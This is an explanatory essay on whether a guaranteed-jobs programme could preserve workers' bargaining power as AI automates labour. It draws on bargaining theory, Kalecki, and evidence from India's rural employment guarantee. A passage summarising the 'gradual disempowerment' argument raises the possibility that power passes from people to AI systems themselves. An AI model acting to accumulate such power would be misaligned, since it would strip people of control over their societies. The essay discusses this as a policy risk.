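# Can guaranteed employment preserve people's bargaining power in an automated economy?

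## What a job guarantee is, and why automation threatens people's bargaining power

A job guarantee is a standing public offer of paid work, at a set wage, to everyone eligible who asks for it. The idea predates computers, and most of its supporters have defended it as a remedy for recessions, poverty and bad jobs. Artificial intelligence has brought it new interest because, if machines come to do most of the work that firms now pay people for, people stand to lose their wages and much of their bargaining power. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms from another party because refusing or disrupting the deal would harm that party. A government can replace lost wages with cash payments, but it is much less clear whether a promise of work could also preserve people's bargaining power.

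*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a US House bill that would tax major AI companies on either tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2% and 3% while unemployment is 5% or lower, and would rise as unemployment rises. The money would pay for jobs in house building, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In September 2026, Massachusetts congresswoman Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a full federal job guarantee. Her press release, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), cites joblessness, low pay and discrimination as the reasons for it. The link to AI comes instead from Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). Gene Sperling, who ran the White House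 National Economic Council under two presidents, wants full employment to be the goal if AI destroys jobs, and complains in *On AI* (2026) that the debate has instead settled on paying everyone an equal dividend.

### Five design features

Paying for jobs is a different thing from guaranteeing them, and five choices of design make the difference.

Job guarantees differ most obviously in who is eligible. Pressley's resolution covers all adults who want work. India's rural employment guarantee, enacted in 2005, promised each rural household 100 days of work. People could claim it while holding other work, as the economist Pavlina Tcherneva notes in her survey of the main programmes (Tcherneva 2022, in *The Job Guarantee and Economic Democracy*). France's "zero long-term unemployment" scheme takes only people who have been out of work for a long time, and only in certain areas.

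The wage determines how much a guaranteed job is worth to someone who is already employed. The French scheme pays the national minimum wage. Main Street Independent puts the wage in the American proposal at $25 an hour or more, enough that many private employers would have to raise pay or lose staff.

People also need a way to enforce a guarantee. Indian law required the authorities to offer work within 15 days of a request and to pay within 15 days of the work. But Tcherneva reports that chronic underfunding delayed wages, so a legal right can weaken in practice without any change to the law.

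The last two choices, who picks the work and who pays, affect power most directly. In India, open village assemblies chose the projects, and higher authorities could overturn their choices only for breaking the programme's basic rules. In France, participants help design their own jobs. In Hungary's public works, the mayor or the central government decides, and an official who hands out tasks can favour a supporter or punish a critic. Whoever funds the jobs also has power, because they can stop paying. Under Pressley's plan, the federal government would pay and localities would run the jobs, while the French areas redirect money the state already spends on long-term unemployment.

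Governments have hired unemployed people far more often than they have guaranteed anyone a job. Public works programmes may ration places, close when a crisis passes, or compel people to take part. Workfare is not a job guarantee either, because it makes work a condition of benefits. Tcherneva calls the Hungarian scheme a "Job Obligation", because people who refuse the work lose their benefits, and in some cases the wage is lower than the benefit it replaces. A workable test is whether everyone who asks gets a job and anyone who declines keeps whatever else the law provides. Few programmes meet both conditions for a whole population. Among large programmes, India's came closest, but it covered only rural areas, and only for part of the year. Most of the evidence on job guarantees therefore comes from partial versions.

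### From the right to work to a labour standard

Tcherneva traces the demand for a right to employment back at least to the French constitution of 1793. In *L'Organisation du travail* (1839), the socialist Louis Blanc proposed meeting that demand through workshops financed by the state and run by the workers. After the revolution of February 1848, a provisional government that included Blanc promised work to every citizen and opened National Workshops in Paris. A more conservative assembly moved to close them that June. Workers had won the promise through the February uprising, but when they revolted again to defend it, the army crushed them within days.

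The right to a job returned in the twentieth century in declarations that did not oblige any government to hire people. Franklin Roosevelt included it in his list of economic rights in 1944, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included it in Article 23 in 1948.

Hyman Minsky, an American economist best known for his work on financial crises, proposed that the government act as an "employer of last resort", hiring anyone willing to work at a fixed base wage. The pool of public workers would grow when private firms lay people off and shrink when firms hire again at better pay, which would steady incomes without officials having to predict the business cycle. Minsky wanted "to divorce the offer of employment from the profitability of employment". He had recessions in mind, but the separation matters more under automation, because a public employer that does not need to make money from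 its workers could go on hiring after private firms had stopped.

Tcherneva's *After the Wreckage*, a working paper of April 2026, recasts the job guarantee as a permanent labour standard. She had defended Minsky's version since the 1990s, but her view began to shift when she studied Argentina's Plan Jefes, a jobs programme of the early 2000s whose designers drew partly on work by her and her colleagues. She now thinks the stabiliser is too small for the problem. She argues that firms hold down labour costs in good years as well as bad ones, through wage theft, unpredictable schedules, missing benefits and classing employees as contractors. A public job with regular hours, health cover, paid leave, free child care and the right to organise would give workers an alternative. In her example, an Uber driver could leave to run a local meals service, and that departure would force every firm that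 relies on contract drivers to improve its terms. She also no longer believes the programme should stay as small as possible, and wants it to help rebuild public services.

That paper mentions AI only in a list of pressures on working families. This matters because the mechanism assumes the employer needs the driver, and AI could remove that need.

### Where ordinary people's power comes from

People can get what they want from firms and governments in at least six ways, and automation does not affect them all equally. Most of what follows draws on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which discusses all six as part of a longer argument.

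The most familiar source of bargaining power is withholding work. When workers strike or resign, their employer loses output for as long as replacing them is slow or expensive. A cheap machine that does the same job prevents that loss. In the United States, this source of power was already weak before AI arrived. Hertel-Fernandez (2026) notes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that workers face the technology with union membership at a historic low.

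Paying taxes gives people leverage over governments in much the same way. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings has reason to educate them and keep them healthy, and it needs most of them to pay without coercion. Military and police service is a third source of leverage. Rulers who rely on human soldiers are limited in how badly they can treat the population those soldiers come from, and soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken that constraint.

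Voting is different because the law gives people equal votes regardless of how productive they are. But votes only have effect if officials carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive in form, while politicians rely on AI systems to draft and interpret the law and have less to lose by restricting citizens' rights.

Disruption includes protests, blockades, riots and, in the extreme case, revolution. People without jobs can take part in all of these, which makes disruption an especially important source of bargaining power in a world without much work. But a state with good enough surveillance may stop a protest before it starts.

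Ownership is the one source of power that automation strengthens. When machines do the work, income goes to whoever owns the machines, but most people own little and live on wages. To change that, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on three AI companies, which Osmonbekov says would give Americans a portion of those companies through shares. Ownership doesn't protect people's power permanently, however. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost much of its power to entrepreneurs, an example that Kulveit and his co-authors take from the researcher Beren Millidge.

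### The argument from dependence

Kulveit and colleagues use these observations to argue, in six steps, that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels.

1. Economies, states and cultures at present produce outcomes that people broadly want, though nothing in their nature ensures it.
2. Two things keep them on that course. People steer them on purpose, by voting, buying, boycotting and striking. The systems also run on human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people alive, trained and more or less willing.
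3. As machines take over the labour and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes can drift away from what people want.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harm to people, and AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems act on one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying for rules that let it replace more.
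6. If the drift continues in all of them together, people end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. The authors call this disempowerment, and count it as an existential catastrophe because they expect it to be permanent.

Ordinary competition drives the process. Firms adopt AI because their rivals do, and states adopt it because they fear falling behind other states. In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, but decisions stop depending on them. In the severe outcome, they cannot afford land, energy or food even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

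The argument depends mostly on its second step, and the evidence for that step is historical. States that needed educated workers and motivated conscripts had reason to build schools and extend political rights, while states that live on oil revenue have tended to answer less to their citizens. But dependence cannot fully explain why governments treat people well. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend a great deal on them, largely because they vote. A defender of the argument can reply that pensioners vote in countries whose treasuries and armies still rely on their children. That reply is fair, but it shows how hard the claim is to test, because nobody has yet observed a state that needs almost none of its people, as Kulveit and his co-authors acknowledge.

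*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a closely related argument that states and corporations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. AI that can replace labour across the economy would remove the first reason. Revenue would then come from AI companies and the firms that use their systems, so spending on schools, salaries and welfare would no longer earn a return. People who lost their income would also lose the means to press demands, which would weaken the second reason. A government that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens could fall behind governments that did not.

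The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations. Drago and Laine think the AI version would be worse, because oil runs out and oil states still need some human workers and soldiers. They suggest judging how far the curse has advanced by where a state's revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, compared with roughly 75% from oil in Saudi Arabia.

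Drago and Laine mostly fear that power will pass to a small human elite, while Kulveit and colleagues think it may pass to the AI systems themselves. Drago and Laine also acknowledge exceptions. Norway has oil and treats its citizens very well, and they cite research finding that countries which were already strongly democratic when they struck oil avoided the decline that others suffered. Good institutions can therefore resist the pressure this incentive creates, provided they are in place first. Drago and Laine have less faith in revolt, because a regime that makes concessions under threat can later withdraw them. They propose building AI that augments people, spreading control of it widely and strengthening democratic institutions before the pressure arrives.

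### What guaranteed work could and could not change

A job guarantee most directly addresses the loss of income. In both arguments, people without wages lose the means to press demands, and a public wage would restore some of those means. So would a basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no duty to work. A job may add to people's bargaining power in a way that cash does not, because it brings them together in a workplace where they can form a union or plan a protest. Pressley's proposal includes full union protections. Evidence from real programmes is needed to show whether people in such jobs do organise, and whether anyone listens when they do.

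The guarantee also strengthens workers against private employers, but only those who still need them. A firm that has replaced its drivers with software loses nothing when the drivers leave for better public jobs. The pressure that Tcherneva relies on no longer affects employers once labour becomes economically unnecessary, meaning that a machine can do the work as well for less than the wage a person needs or could get elsewhere.

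Guaranteed work also doesn't make the state depend on its citizens again. Workers in the programme would pay income tax, but out of wages the state had paid them. The state's net revenue would come from AI companies or whoever else could pay. The guarantee would not make soldiers and police any harder to replace, or give anyone a share in the machines.

A job guarantee could make one part of the problem worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when citizens live on state support, the state gains economic leverage over them just as they lose theirs over the state. Their warning is about redistribution in general, but it applies more strongly to a job, which comes with a supervisor, a list of approved tasks and the possibility of dismissal. Tcherneva blames the failings of past programmes on thin funding, temporary design and a lack of political will. This is a reasonable defence of the idea,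 but it also means that the people in those programmes could not make governments keep the programmes going.

How much bargaining power guaranteed jobs give people depends largely on whether anyone would miss the work. A strike by workers who look after people with dementia would hurt families who vote, whereas a strike by workers clearing brush that nobody asked them to clear would save the government money. Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues for public money to create millions of care, teaching and counselling jobs, because people will still want humans in these roles and the shortage is already large: some 8 million American pupils attend schools without a counsellor. Drago and Laine argue that parents may well want human teachers, but the state will have lost its incentive to fund schools. A guarantee written into law is meant to supply that incentive by political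 means, but it lasts only as long as people have the political strength to defend it.

Among other remedies, Kulveit and colleagues consider taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors, which is closely related to a job guarantee. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more output a country gives up to keep people involved, the stronger the temptation to get round the rules, and countries that don't make this sacrifice may come to dominate those that do.

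### How near this is

Experts disagree widely about how soon, or whether, most labour will become unnecessary. Sperling cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has described an economy growing 10% a year with 20% of people out of work, and the Goldman Sachs economist Jan Hatzius, who expects AI to add jobs on balance. A forecast that Drago and Laine quoted in 2025 gave a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence before 2045, and AI has advanced quickly since then. In November 2026, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the research organisation Equitable Growth, still called the pace and scale of job losses uncertain. The losses so far look limited. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported in October that widespread unemployment from AI had not materialised, and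 the November figures support this. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) puts American unemployment at 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with Pressley's September claim that it was surging. The low rate makes the labour market look somewhat stronger than it is. Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, and *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) points out that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year and that pay had risen 3% while prices rose 3.7%. An ageing population and lower immigration explain part of the shrinkage, and national totals cannot isolate the effect of AI. They do show that most employers still need people, so for now a worker who can afford to leave a job still has some bargaining power.

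## How a guaranteed job changes the bargain with an employer

A guaranteed job gives a worker something to fall back on if they can't reach a deal with an employer. Economists call this kind of fallback an outside option. In the usual theory of wages, a better outside option raises pay even if the worker never uses it.

The textbook version is called Nash bargaining, after the mathematician John Nash. Let *r* be the worker's outside option and *v* the most the firm would pay. The worker would accept anything above *r* and the firm would pay anything up to *v*, so a deal creates a gain of *v* − *r* for the two of them to divide. If the worker's share of that gain is *b*, the wage is

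*w* = *r* + *b*(*v* − *r*)

Suppose a worker produces $30 of value an hour and could earn $10 an hour from casual work. If the worker gets half the difference (*b* = 0.5) on top of that $10, the wage is 10 + 0.5 × 20, or $20. If the government then offers everyone a job at $16 an hour, the wage rises to 16 + 0.5 × 14, or $23. The worker stays with the employer, so the state pays nothing, and the extra $3 comes out of the employer's profit.

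Each extra dollar in a worker's outside option raises the wage by 1 − *b* dollars, where *b* is the worker's share of the gain from the job. A guarantee therefore raises wages most for people who bargain badly. For a worker who gets only a fifth of the gain, a $6 increase in the outside option would raise the wage from $14 to $18.80.

### When a machine can do the work

A firm that can get the same work from a machine for *c* dollars an hour won't pay a person more than *c*, however much the output sells for. In the example, *v* becomes the lower of $30 and *c*.

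If the machine costs $20, the firm's option to buy it lowers the wage from $20 to $15, even though the firm has not bought it. A guaranteed public job paying $16 raises the wage to $18. If the machine costs $12, the wage without the guarantee is $11. With the guarantee, the worker will not accept less than $16 and the firm will not pay more than $12, so the firm installs the machine and the worker takes the public job.

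| Dollars per hour | No usable machine | Machine costs 20 | Machine costs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the firm would pay | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Wage before the guarantee | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Pay after the guarantee | 23 | 18 | 16, from the state |
| Firm's loss if the worker quits, before | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Firm's loss if the worker quits, after | 7 | 2 | No worker left to quit |

The guarantee protects the worker's income in all three columns, and adds the most ($5) where the machine is cheapest. But when the machine costs $12, the worker loses bargaining power because there is no longer an employer to bargain with, and the government sets the pay. The treasury now pays $16 an hour, while the firm's profit falls by only $1, from $19 to $18.

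In this example, the guarantee leads the firm to automate if a machine costs between $10 and $16 an hour. The firm would have kept the worker if the state had not offered $16. Below $10, it would have automated anyway. At $12 an hour, for instance, society pays for the machine and gets an hour of public work in exchange, so it comes out ahead if that work is worth more than $12.

The economist Pascual Restrepo's long-run model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) also caps wages. He assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. An hour of human work then frees the computing power that would otherwise have done it, and wages settle at or below the value of that computing power. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before such AI arrived. But they stop rising with the economy,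 so labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. His model has competitive markets and no bargaining, so it supports the cap *c* but not the split between worker and firm. It also doesn't determine whether the machine for any given job will cost $12 or $20.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of automation lowers wages even before firms automate. Arnoud (2019), in *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, used US survey data and an index of how easily each job could be automated, and found lower pay where the threat was greater, even without adoption. The effect was stronger in more unionised labour markets. The formula implies this, since each dollar's fall in *v* lowers the wage by *b* dollars, and *b* is larger for unionised workers. Leduc and Liu (2024) included the same threat in a model of the business cycle, where firms' option to automate limits wage growth during booms.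 They argue that this helps explain why employment fluctuates so much more than pay.

### How far to trust the formula

The best test of whether a better outside option raises wages found almost no effect. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2018) studied four large reforms in Austria that changed the unemployment benefits workers would receive if they lost their jobs. Standard bargaining models predict that an extra dollar of benefit should raise wages by 24 to 48 cents. The estimated rise was less than one cent, and the data ruled out anything above three cents. The wages of low-paid workers and recently unemployed people responded no more than those of others. At the Austrian rate, lifting the outside option from $10 to $16 would add less than six cents to the $20 wage, not $3.

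Unemployment benefit is a weaker alternative than a job, however, because it runs out and few employers would believe a worker who threatened to live on it. Someone earning $11 can take a public job at $16 without bargaining. So the Austrian result casts serious doubt on the raise from $20 to $23, but much less on the claim that firms could no longer fill jobs at $11. A guarantee probably does more to raise the lowest wages than to help people who already earn more than the public wage bargain for a raise. India's rural programme offers a more direct test because it gave farm workers a competing job.

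The formula also covers only one worker leaving alone, and it leaves out the time it takes to install machines. If the whole workforce strikes and the machines take six months to install, the firm loses up to $30 an hour per worker for those six months, however cheap the machines are afterwards. A guarantee might lengthen a strike by giving strikers somewhere to earn money, if its rules let them enrol.

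The formula also leaves out prices. The $16 buys less if landlords raise rents when pay goes up, and more if automation makes goods cheaper. The formula treats the job as fixed too, though firms may find new tasks in which a person is worth more than a machine, or use machines to make their remaining workers more productive. Either would raise *v*. Restrepo doubts that new tasks can keep wages up in the long run. In his model, machines eventually do some or all of every kind of work that growth depends on, and the work left entirely to people, perhaps in crafts or hospitality, pays less than it would cost to automate.

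### Employers with few rivals

A wage floor need not destroy jobs under monopsony, where employers face so little competition for workers that they can hold wages down. *A Theory of Employment Guarantees* (Basu, Chau and Kanbur, 2006) analyzes the effects of a job guarantee in such a market.

Suppose a town has one employer, and each worker produces $30 an hour. Because some people live further away or find job-hunting harder, the employer must raise its hourly wage by 50 cents for each additional person it wants. It can hire 30 people at $15. To hire one more, it would have to pay the newcomer $15.50 and give the other 30 a 50-cent raise, which would add $30.50 an hour to its wage bill for someone who produces $30. So it stops at 30 people, though many more would work for less than the $30 an hour they would produce.

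Now the government offers a job at $16 that is just as easy to reach. The employer has to pay everyone $16 however many people it hires, so hiring fewer no longer keeps the wage down. At that wage 32 people are willing to work, and the employer hires all of them. The offer alone has raised both pay and private employment, and nobody has taken a public job.

Basu and colleagues show that a job guarantee can increase private employment only under some conditions. If employers already compete fully for workers, a guarantee can at best leave private employment unchanged. Under monopsony, where employers face little competition for workers, private employment first rises and then falls as the guaranteed wage goes up, and it disappears once the state pays more than a worker produces for the firm. Making public jobs easier to get has a similar effect. So even if a study finds that the latest increase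 in a programme's wage reduced private hiring, private hiring may still be higher than it would have been without the programme.

If the employer in this example could also use a $20 machine, it would hire only 20 people, at $10, and use machines for the rest of the work. A $16 guarantee would again bring hiring to 32 people, with the added workers replacing machines. But if the machine were $12, the same guarantee would end private hiring altogether. The argument from monopsony therefore holds in an automated economy only for work in which people are cheaper than machines at the guaranteed wage.

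Employers must also believe that the government would hire everyone who asked for a job. Basu and colleagues found that a government that cares only about efficiency may fail to raise wages, because employers can see that it would rather not create public jobs that produce less than private ones. A government that also cares about poverty would create those jobs, so employers believe its promise and the market works better. Their paper mentions that the Indian state of Maharashtra raised the wage in its employment guarantee and afterwards provided less work. Employers who expect the government to cut back in this way have little reason to raise pay.

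### Kalecki and the threat of dismissal

If a guarantee can raise wages and sometimes even private employment, it is less obvious why business would oppose it. Economists still cite the explanation that the Polish economist Michał Kalecki gave in his 1943 paper *Political Aspects of Full Employment*. He wrote that most economists by then accepted that government spending could secure full employment, and he thought the obstacle was political.

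Sawyer's (2023) anniversary reassessment of Kalecki sets out the objections that Kalecki expected from business. When jobs depend on private investment, a government has to avoid anything that might upset business confidence, which gives business leaders power over policy. Public spending that secures jobs directly would reduce that power. Business would also object to how the money was spent, particularly on subsidies for ordinary people's consumption, which offend the principle that people should earn their living. The objection that has drawn the most attention is that if full employment lasted, workers would no longer fear dismissal and would grow more confident, and the boss would lose standing.

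In the worked example, dismissal costs the worker $10 an hour before the guarantee and $7 after it. The formula holds *b* constant, but Kalecki expected workers who no longer feared the sack to demand a larger share. He did not see profit as the main issue, because large firms could pass higher wages on in their prices. The resulting inflation would hurt people living on interest. He expected these people and large firms to join in pushing governments back towards cutting deficits, so that full employment would come only at the top of each boom. He also argued that fascist governments had achieved full employment by removing the political obstacles to it. In Germany that included abolishing independent unions, so almost no workers could bargain over their jobs even though nearly everyone had one.

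A 1945 US Senate bill soon tested Kalecki's predictions. It would have required the federal government to estimate each year how many jobs were needed for full employment and to make up any shortfall. Sawyer cites the economist George Feiwell's judgement that most of the objections Kalecki foresaw came up in the debate. *Jobs for All*, a left-wing essay in favour of a job guarantee, recounts how the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the main farmers' lobby campaigned against the bill and defeated it. A 1973 federal jobs programme disturbed business much less, because it hired only unemployed people and aimed to train them for private firms, so it took no workers from other employers.

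This pattern fits Kalecki's theory but doesn't prove it, because employers who dislike taxes and deficits would have opposed the larger plan anyway. If he was right, automation should weaken the opposition. A firm with hardly any employees doesn't need to worry about workplace discipline, and might object to a job guarantee only because of the tax. Governments could then find a guarantee easier to pass, but by that time it would no longer give workers bargaining power.

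### Competition from the state, and what it might cost

Supporters like Tcherneva want a job guarantee because it would make employers fear losing workers. She compares it to public schools, libraries and the post office, which guarantee access to a service and discipline private providers by giving people an alternative. In her view, pressure on private employers is "a feature, not a bug". In *The Death of the Social Contract and the Enshittification of Jobs*, Tcherneva (2025) expects that pressure to serve the same purpose as labour regulation without depending on inspectors and lawsuits. She says many American workers cannot easily take their skills to a rival because of non-compete clauses or contracts that make them repay training costs if they quit. She hopes public jobs that teach skills would make it easier to move.

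Critics object that firms would pass the cost on to customers, and that workers would then need higher wages to keep up. Mitchell and Watts (2005), in *A Comparison of the Macroeconomic Consequences of Basic Income and Job Guarantee*, reply that a buffer stock, Minsky's pool of public workers on a fixed wage, would control inflation. If private wages and prices start to climb, the government raises taxes or cuts other spending until private firms lay people off. Those people move into public jobs at the fixed wage, which eases the pressure on wages and prices. Governments already fight inflation in much this way, except that the people who lose their jobs become unemployed. Mitchell and Watts call the share of public jobs needed to keep inflation steady the NAIBER, after the NAIRU, the unemployment rate that supposedly does the same.

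Their reply works only if the public job pays less than most private ones. Mitchell and Watts would set its pay at the minimum wage to avoid disturbing private pay, and they warn that paying market wages would undermine the control of inflation. In the worked example, a guarantee at $10 would leave the $20 wage unchanged. It would still help anyone with nothing to fall back on, but it would put little pressure on an employer who already pays more. Tcherneva now wants prevailing wages where they apply, which gives up part of the protection against inflation. Her plan to rebuild public services might well relieve household budgets, but it is not a way to stop a wage-price spiral. The buffer-stock case for controlling inflation therefore weakens as the guarantee strengthens workers against employers.

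The other common objection is that public jobs would crowd out private ones. Tcherneva (2026) presented results from her institute's economic model in which an American guarantee would add 1.2 to 2.5 million private jobs, presumably because people in public jobs spend their wages. The same results suggest prices would be about 2% to 4% higher than without the guarantee, since national income rises by 2.8% to 5.7% in money terms but only 0.8% to 1.7% in real terms. Kasy and Lehner (2023), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, list crowding out among the risks of a guarantee. In the Austrian town they studied, short-term unemployment rose slightly, but total unemployment clearly fell.

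The buffer stock and the forecast of extra private jobs both depend on firms hiring people when demand rises. A firm that can add machines for $12 an hour would do that instead. The extra spending would still raise output, but workers who entered the public pool during a downturn would have no private jobs to return to when the downturn ended.

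## India's rural job guarantee: what it did to wages

India's rural job guarantee began in 2006 and ran for two decades under a law known as MGNREGA. It gave farm workers a public job to fall back on when a landowner offered too little pay.

### How the 2005 act worked

Earlier Indian governments set a budget for rural public works and hired as many people as the money covered. The ministers who proposed the *Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act, 2005* complained that the main scheme had barely created enough work in 2002–03 and 2003–04 to give each poor rural household 20 days a year. Under their act, the amount of work depended on demand. Every rural household, poor or not, could claim up to 100 days a year, shared among its adults, if they volunteered for unskilled manual labour. The state's minimum wage for farm labourers applied until the central government set a daily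 wage for the programme.

If the authorities did not offer work within 15 days, the state government owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. The law, as reproduced on the legal site Lawgist, set the allowance at a minimum of a quarter of the programme wage for the first 30 days of the year and at least half after that. This was a much weaker fallback than the job. In the earlier worked example, someone who asked for the $16 public job and received the minimum allowance would have $4 an hour, less than casual work paid. The law also made the allowance subject to the state's "economic capacity", which gave officials an excuse not to pay it.

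*General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2017), the working paper on the programme's main experiment, describes how the programme ran in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. Village councils proposed projects, and sub-district offices approved them. Most projects were small irrigation works, minor roads and land clearance, and workers earned piece rates.

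About 600 million people lived in households that could apply, but many who asked for work did not get it. Sukhtankar, reviewing research on the programme, calls "guarantee" a misnomer because officials rationed access. The job's value as an outside option therefore depended on how well local officials ran the programme, which is what the experiment in Andhra Pradesh changed.

### The Andhra Pradesh experiment

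In 2010 the Andhra Pradesh government was introducing "Smartcards", a payment system that checked workers' identities biometrically. The government let three economists randomise the order in which 157 sub-districts, with about 62,500 people each, received the system. In the sub-districts that got it early, workers waited less time for their wages, lost less to theft by officials and found it easier to get work. The reform therefore made the public job a better alternative without the state spending more on the programme.

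Randomising whole sub-districts let the economists compare one labour market with another. If they had randomised individual workers, a landowner would probably have paid workers in both groups the same, and the comparison would have missed any effect on local wages.

Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, found that the reform raised the earnings of beneficiary households by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. The average gain was about 9,600 rupees a year, of which only roughly 1,300 rupees (14%) came from the programme's public jobs. The rest came mostly from higher private wages and more private work.

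Workers could walk or cycle to jobs in a neighbouring sub-district, so the reform could also raise wages in places that had not yet received it. Simply comparing places with and without the reform would then understate its effect. The economists corrected for this by measuring how many of the villages within 20 kilometres of each village had the new system. *Supplement to "General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs"* (2023) gives the corrected estimates below. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors and should contain the true effect about 95% of the time.

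| Effect of the reform | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Household income, rupees a year | +9,579 | +700 to +18,500 |
| Lowest daily wage a worker would accept, rupees | +6.9 | +0.6 to +13 |
| Daily wage received from private employers, rupees | +13 | +5 to +21 |
| Days of private paid work in June | +1.4 | −0.2 to +3.0 |
| Days of programme work in June | +1.3 | +0.2 to +2.4 |
| Days self-employed or not working in June | −2.4 | −3.9 to −0.9 |

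The rise in private wages is the firmest of these results. The estimate stays between 8 and 18 rupees whether the economists widen the circle to 30 kilometres, shrink it to 10, weight nearby villages more heavily or assume that some of the comparison areas had partly received the reform. The increase in private work is less certain, because its range includes zero and the estimate weakens under some of the same checks. The data show fairly clearly that private employment didn't collapse when wages rose. The additional days of paid work, public and private, replaced days on which people had been idle or working for themselves.

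Consumer prices did not noticeably change, so households could buy more with their higher incomes. But the gain did little to help workers hold out in a dispute, because households' savings did not clearly rise. Their debts grew by about 20,000 rupees, roughly two years' worth of the income gain. Muralidharan and his co-authors suggested in the working paper that higher incomes had made it easier to borrow and invest.

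The experiment improved an existing guarantee, and after two years only half the payments in the reformed areas used the biometric check, so introducing a well-run programme from nothing could have had a larger effect. The wage figures cover only June, when the programme was at its busiest, and only households registered for it, which were about half of those in rural Andhra Pradesh.

### Why landowners' market power is the likeliest explanation

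Pay can rise without a fall in hiring when few employers compete for workers, as in the last section's monopsony example. But the same pattern would appear if farms had become more productive, or if workers had spent their new income locally and created jobs. Muralidharan and colleagues used several pieces of evidence to choose between these explanations.

Surveyors measured the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will accept a job, by asking workers whether they would have worked for 20 rupees a day, then 25, and so on until they said yes. In the reformed areas, workers held out for about 7 rupees more. We would expect this if the public job had become a better alternative, but people also hold out for more when they know that other farms are paying more.

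The last section's bargaining formula can't easily explain the size of the wage rise either, because it predicts that wages rise by less than the outside option. Here private wages rose by about 13 rupees and reservation wages by about 7. The ranges overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that something besides one-to-one bargaining helped raise wages.

Landowners' returns are better evidence against the productivity explanation. If new ponds and roads had made farms more productive, owners could have paid more and still earned at least as much from their land. Their returns fell instead, so part of what workers gained probably came from landowners. The working paper also calculates that the reform could have added at most 1% to the rural capital stock, far too little to raise wages this much.

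The most specific test of market power used land ownership. The economists scored each village with a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each owner's share of the land. A village where one family owns all the land scores 1, and a village of ten equal farms scores 0.1. Private employment grew more in villages with higher scores. The monopsony model predicts this, since a dominant landowner has the most power to hold wages down by hiring less. However, land ownership was not randomly assigned, and villages with one big landlord may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

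Local spending may also have contributed. Businesses outside farming multiplied and hired more workers despite higher wages, and Muralidharan and colleagues accept that local demand may partly explain this. However, they found no clear rise in consumption in their household survey, and the business results are considerably weaker in one of the alternative calculations in the supplement. Market power seems the best single explanation for higher wages without lost jobs, but the evidence for it is indirect.

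### What the staged rollout showed

Before anyone ran an experiment on the programme, economists studied it by comparing districts that had it with districts still waiting. They could do this because the government introduced it in phases, adding batches of districts in 2007 and 2008. Imbert and Papp (2015), in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, found that private wages rose faster in the early districts. They also calculated that the poor's gains from these higher wages were large, even compared with participants' direct gains from the programme. This fits well with the later finding that most of the extra income came from private employers.

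The two studies have different findings on private employment. Imbert and Papp found that public hiring crowded out private work, whereas private work appears to have increased in the Andhra Pradesh experiment. The difference may be partly due to method. The government chose poorer districts first, so employment in the early and late districts could have changed differently even without the programme, and comparisons of neighbouring districts miss effects that cross the border. The programme's effects may also have differed, because Imbert and Papp studied its arrival across India, and landowners' market power varies from place to place. The experiment has the stronger design, but its employment estimate is imprecise. Together, the studies are good evidence that the guarantee raised private wages, but its effect on private jobs remains uncertain.

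Monthly data from 209 districts in 18 states, covering 2000 to 2011, also suggest that the guarantee added an average of 4.8% a year to the growth of real farm wages. Women gained about as much as men, and unskilled workers gained most. But the effect was concentrated in some states and in the agricultural season, when farmers most need workers.

An increase of 4.8% a year could hardly have lasted long, since it compounds to about 26% in five years. A government panel later found that real rural wages had nearly stopped rising in the second half of the 2010s. The guarantee may still have been working then, because in the bargaining model a better outside option raises wages once, and they rise again only if that option improves further. Wages could also have stagnated for other reasons, and might have fallen without the programme. Still, the slowdown is a reason to read the early estimates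 as a one-time gain.

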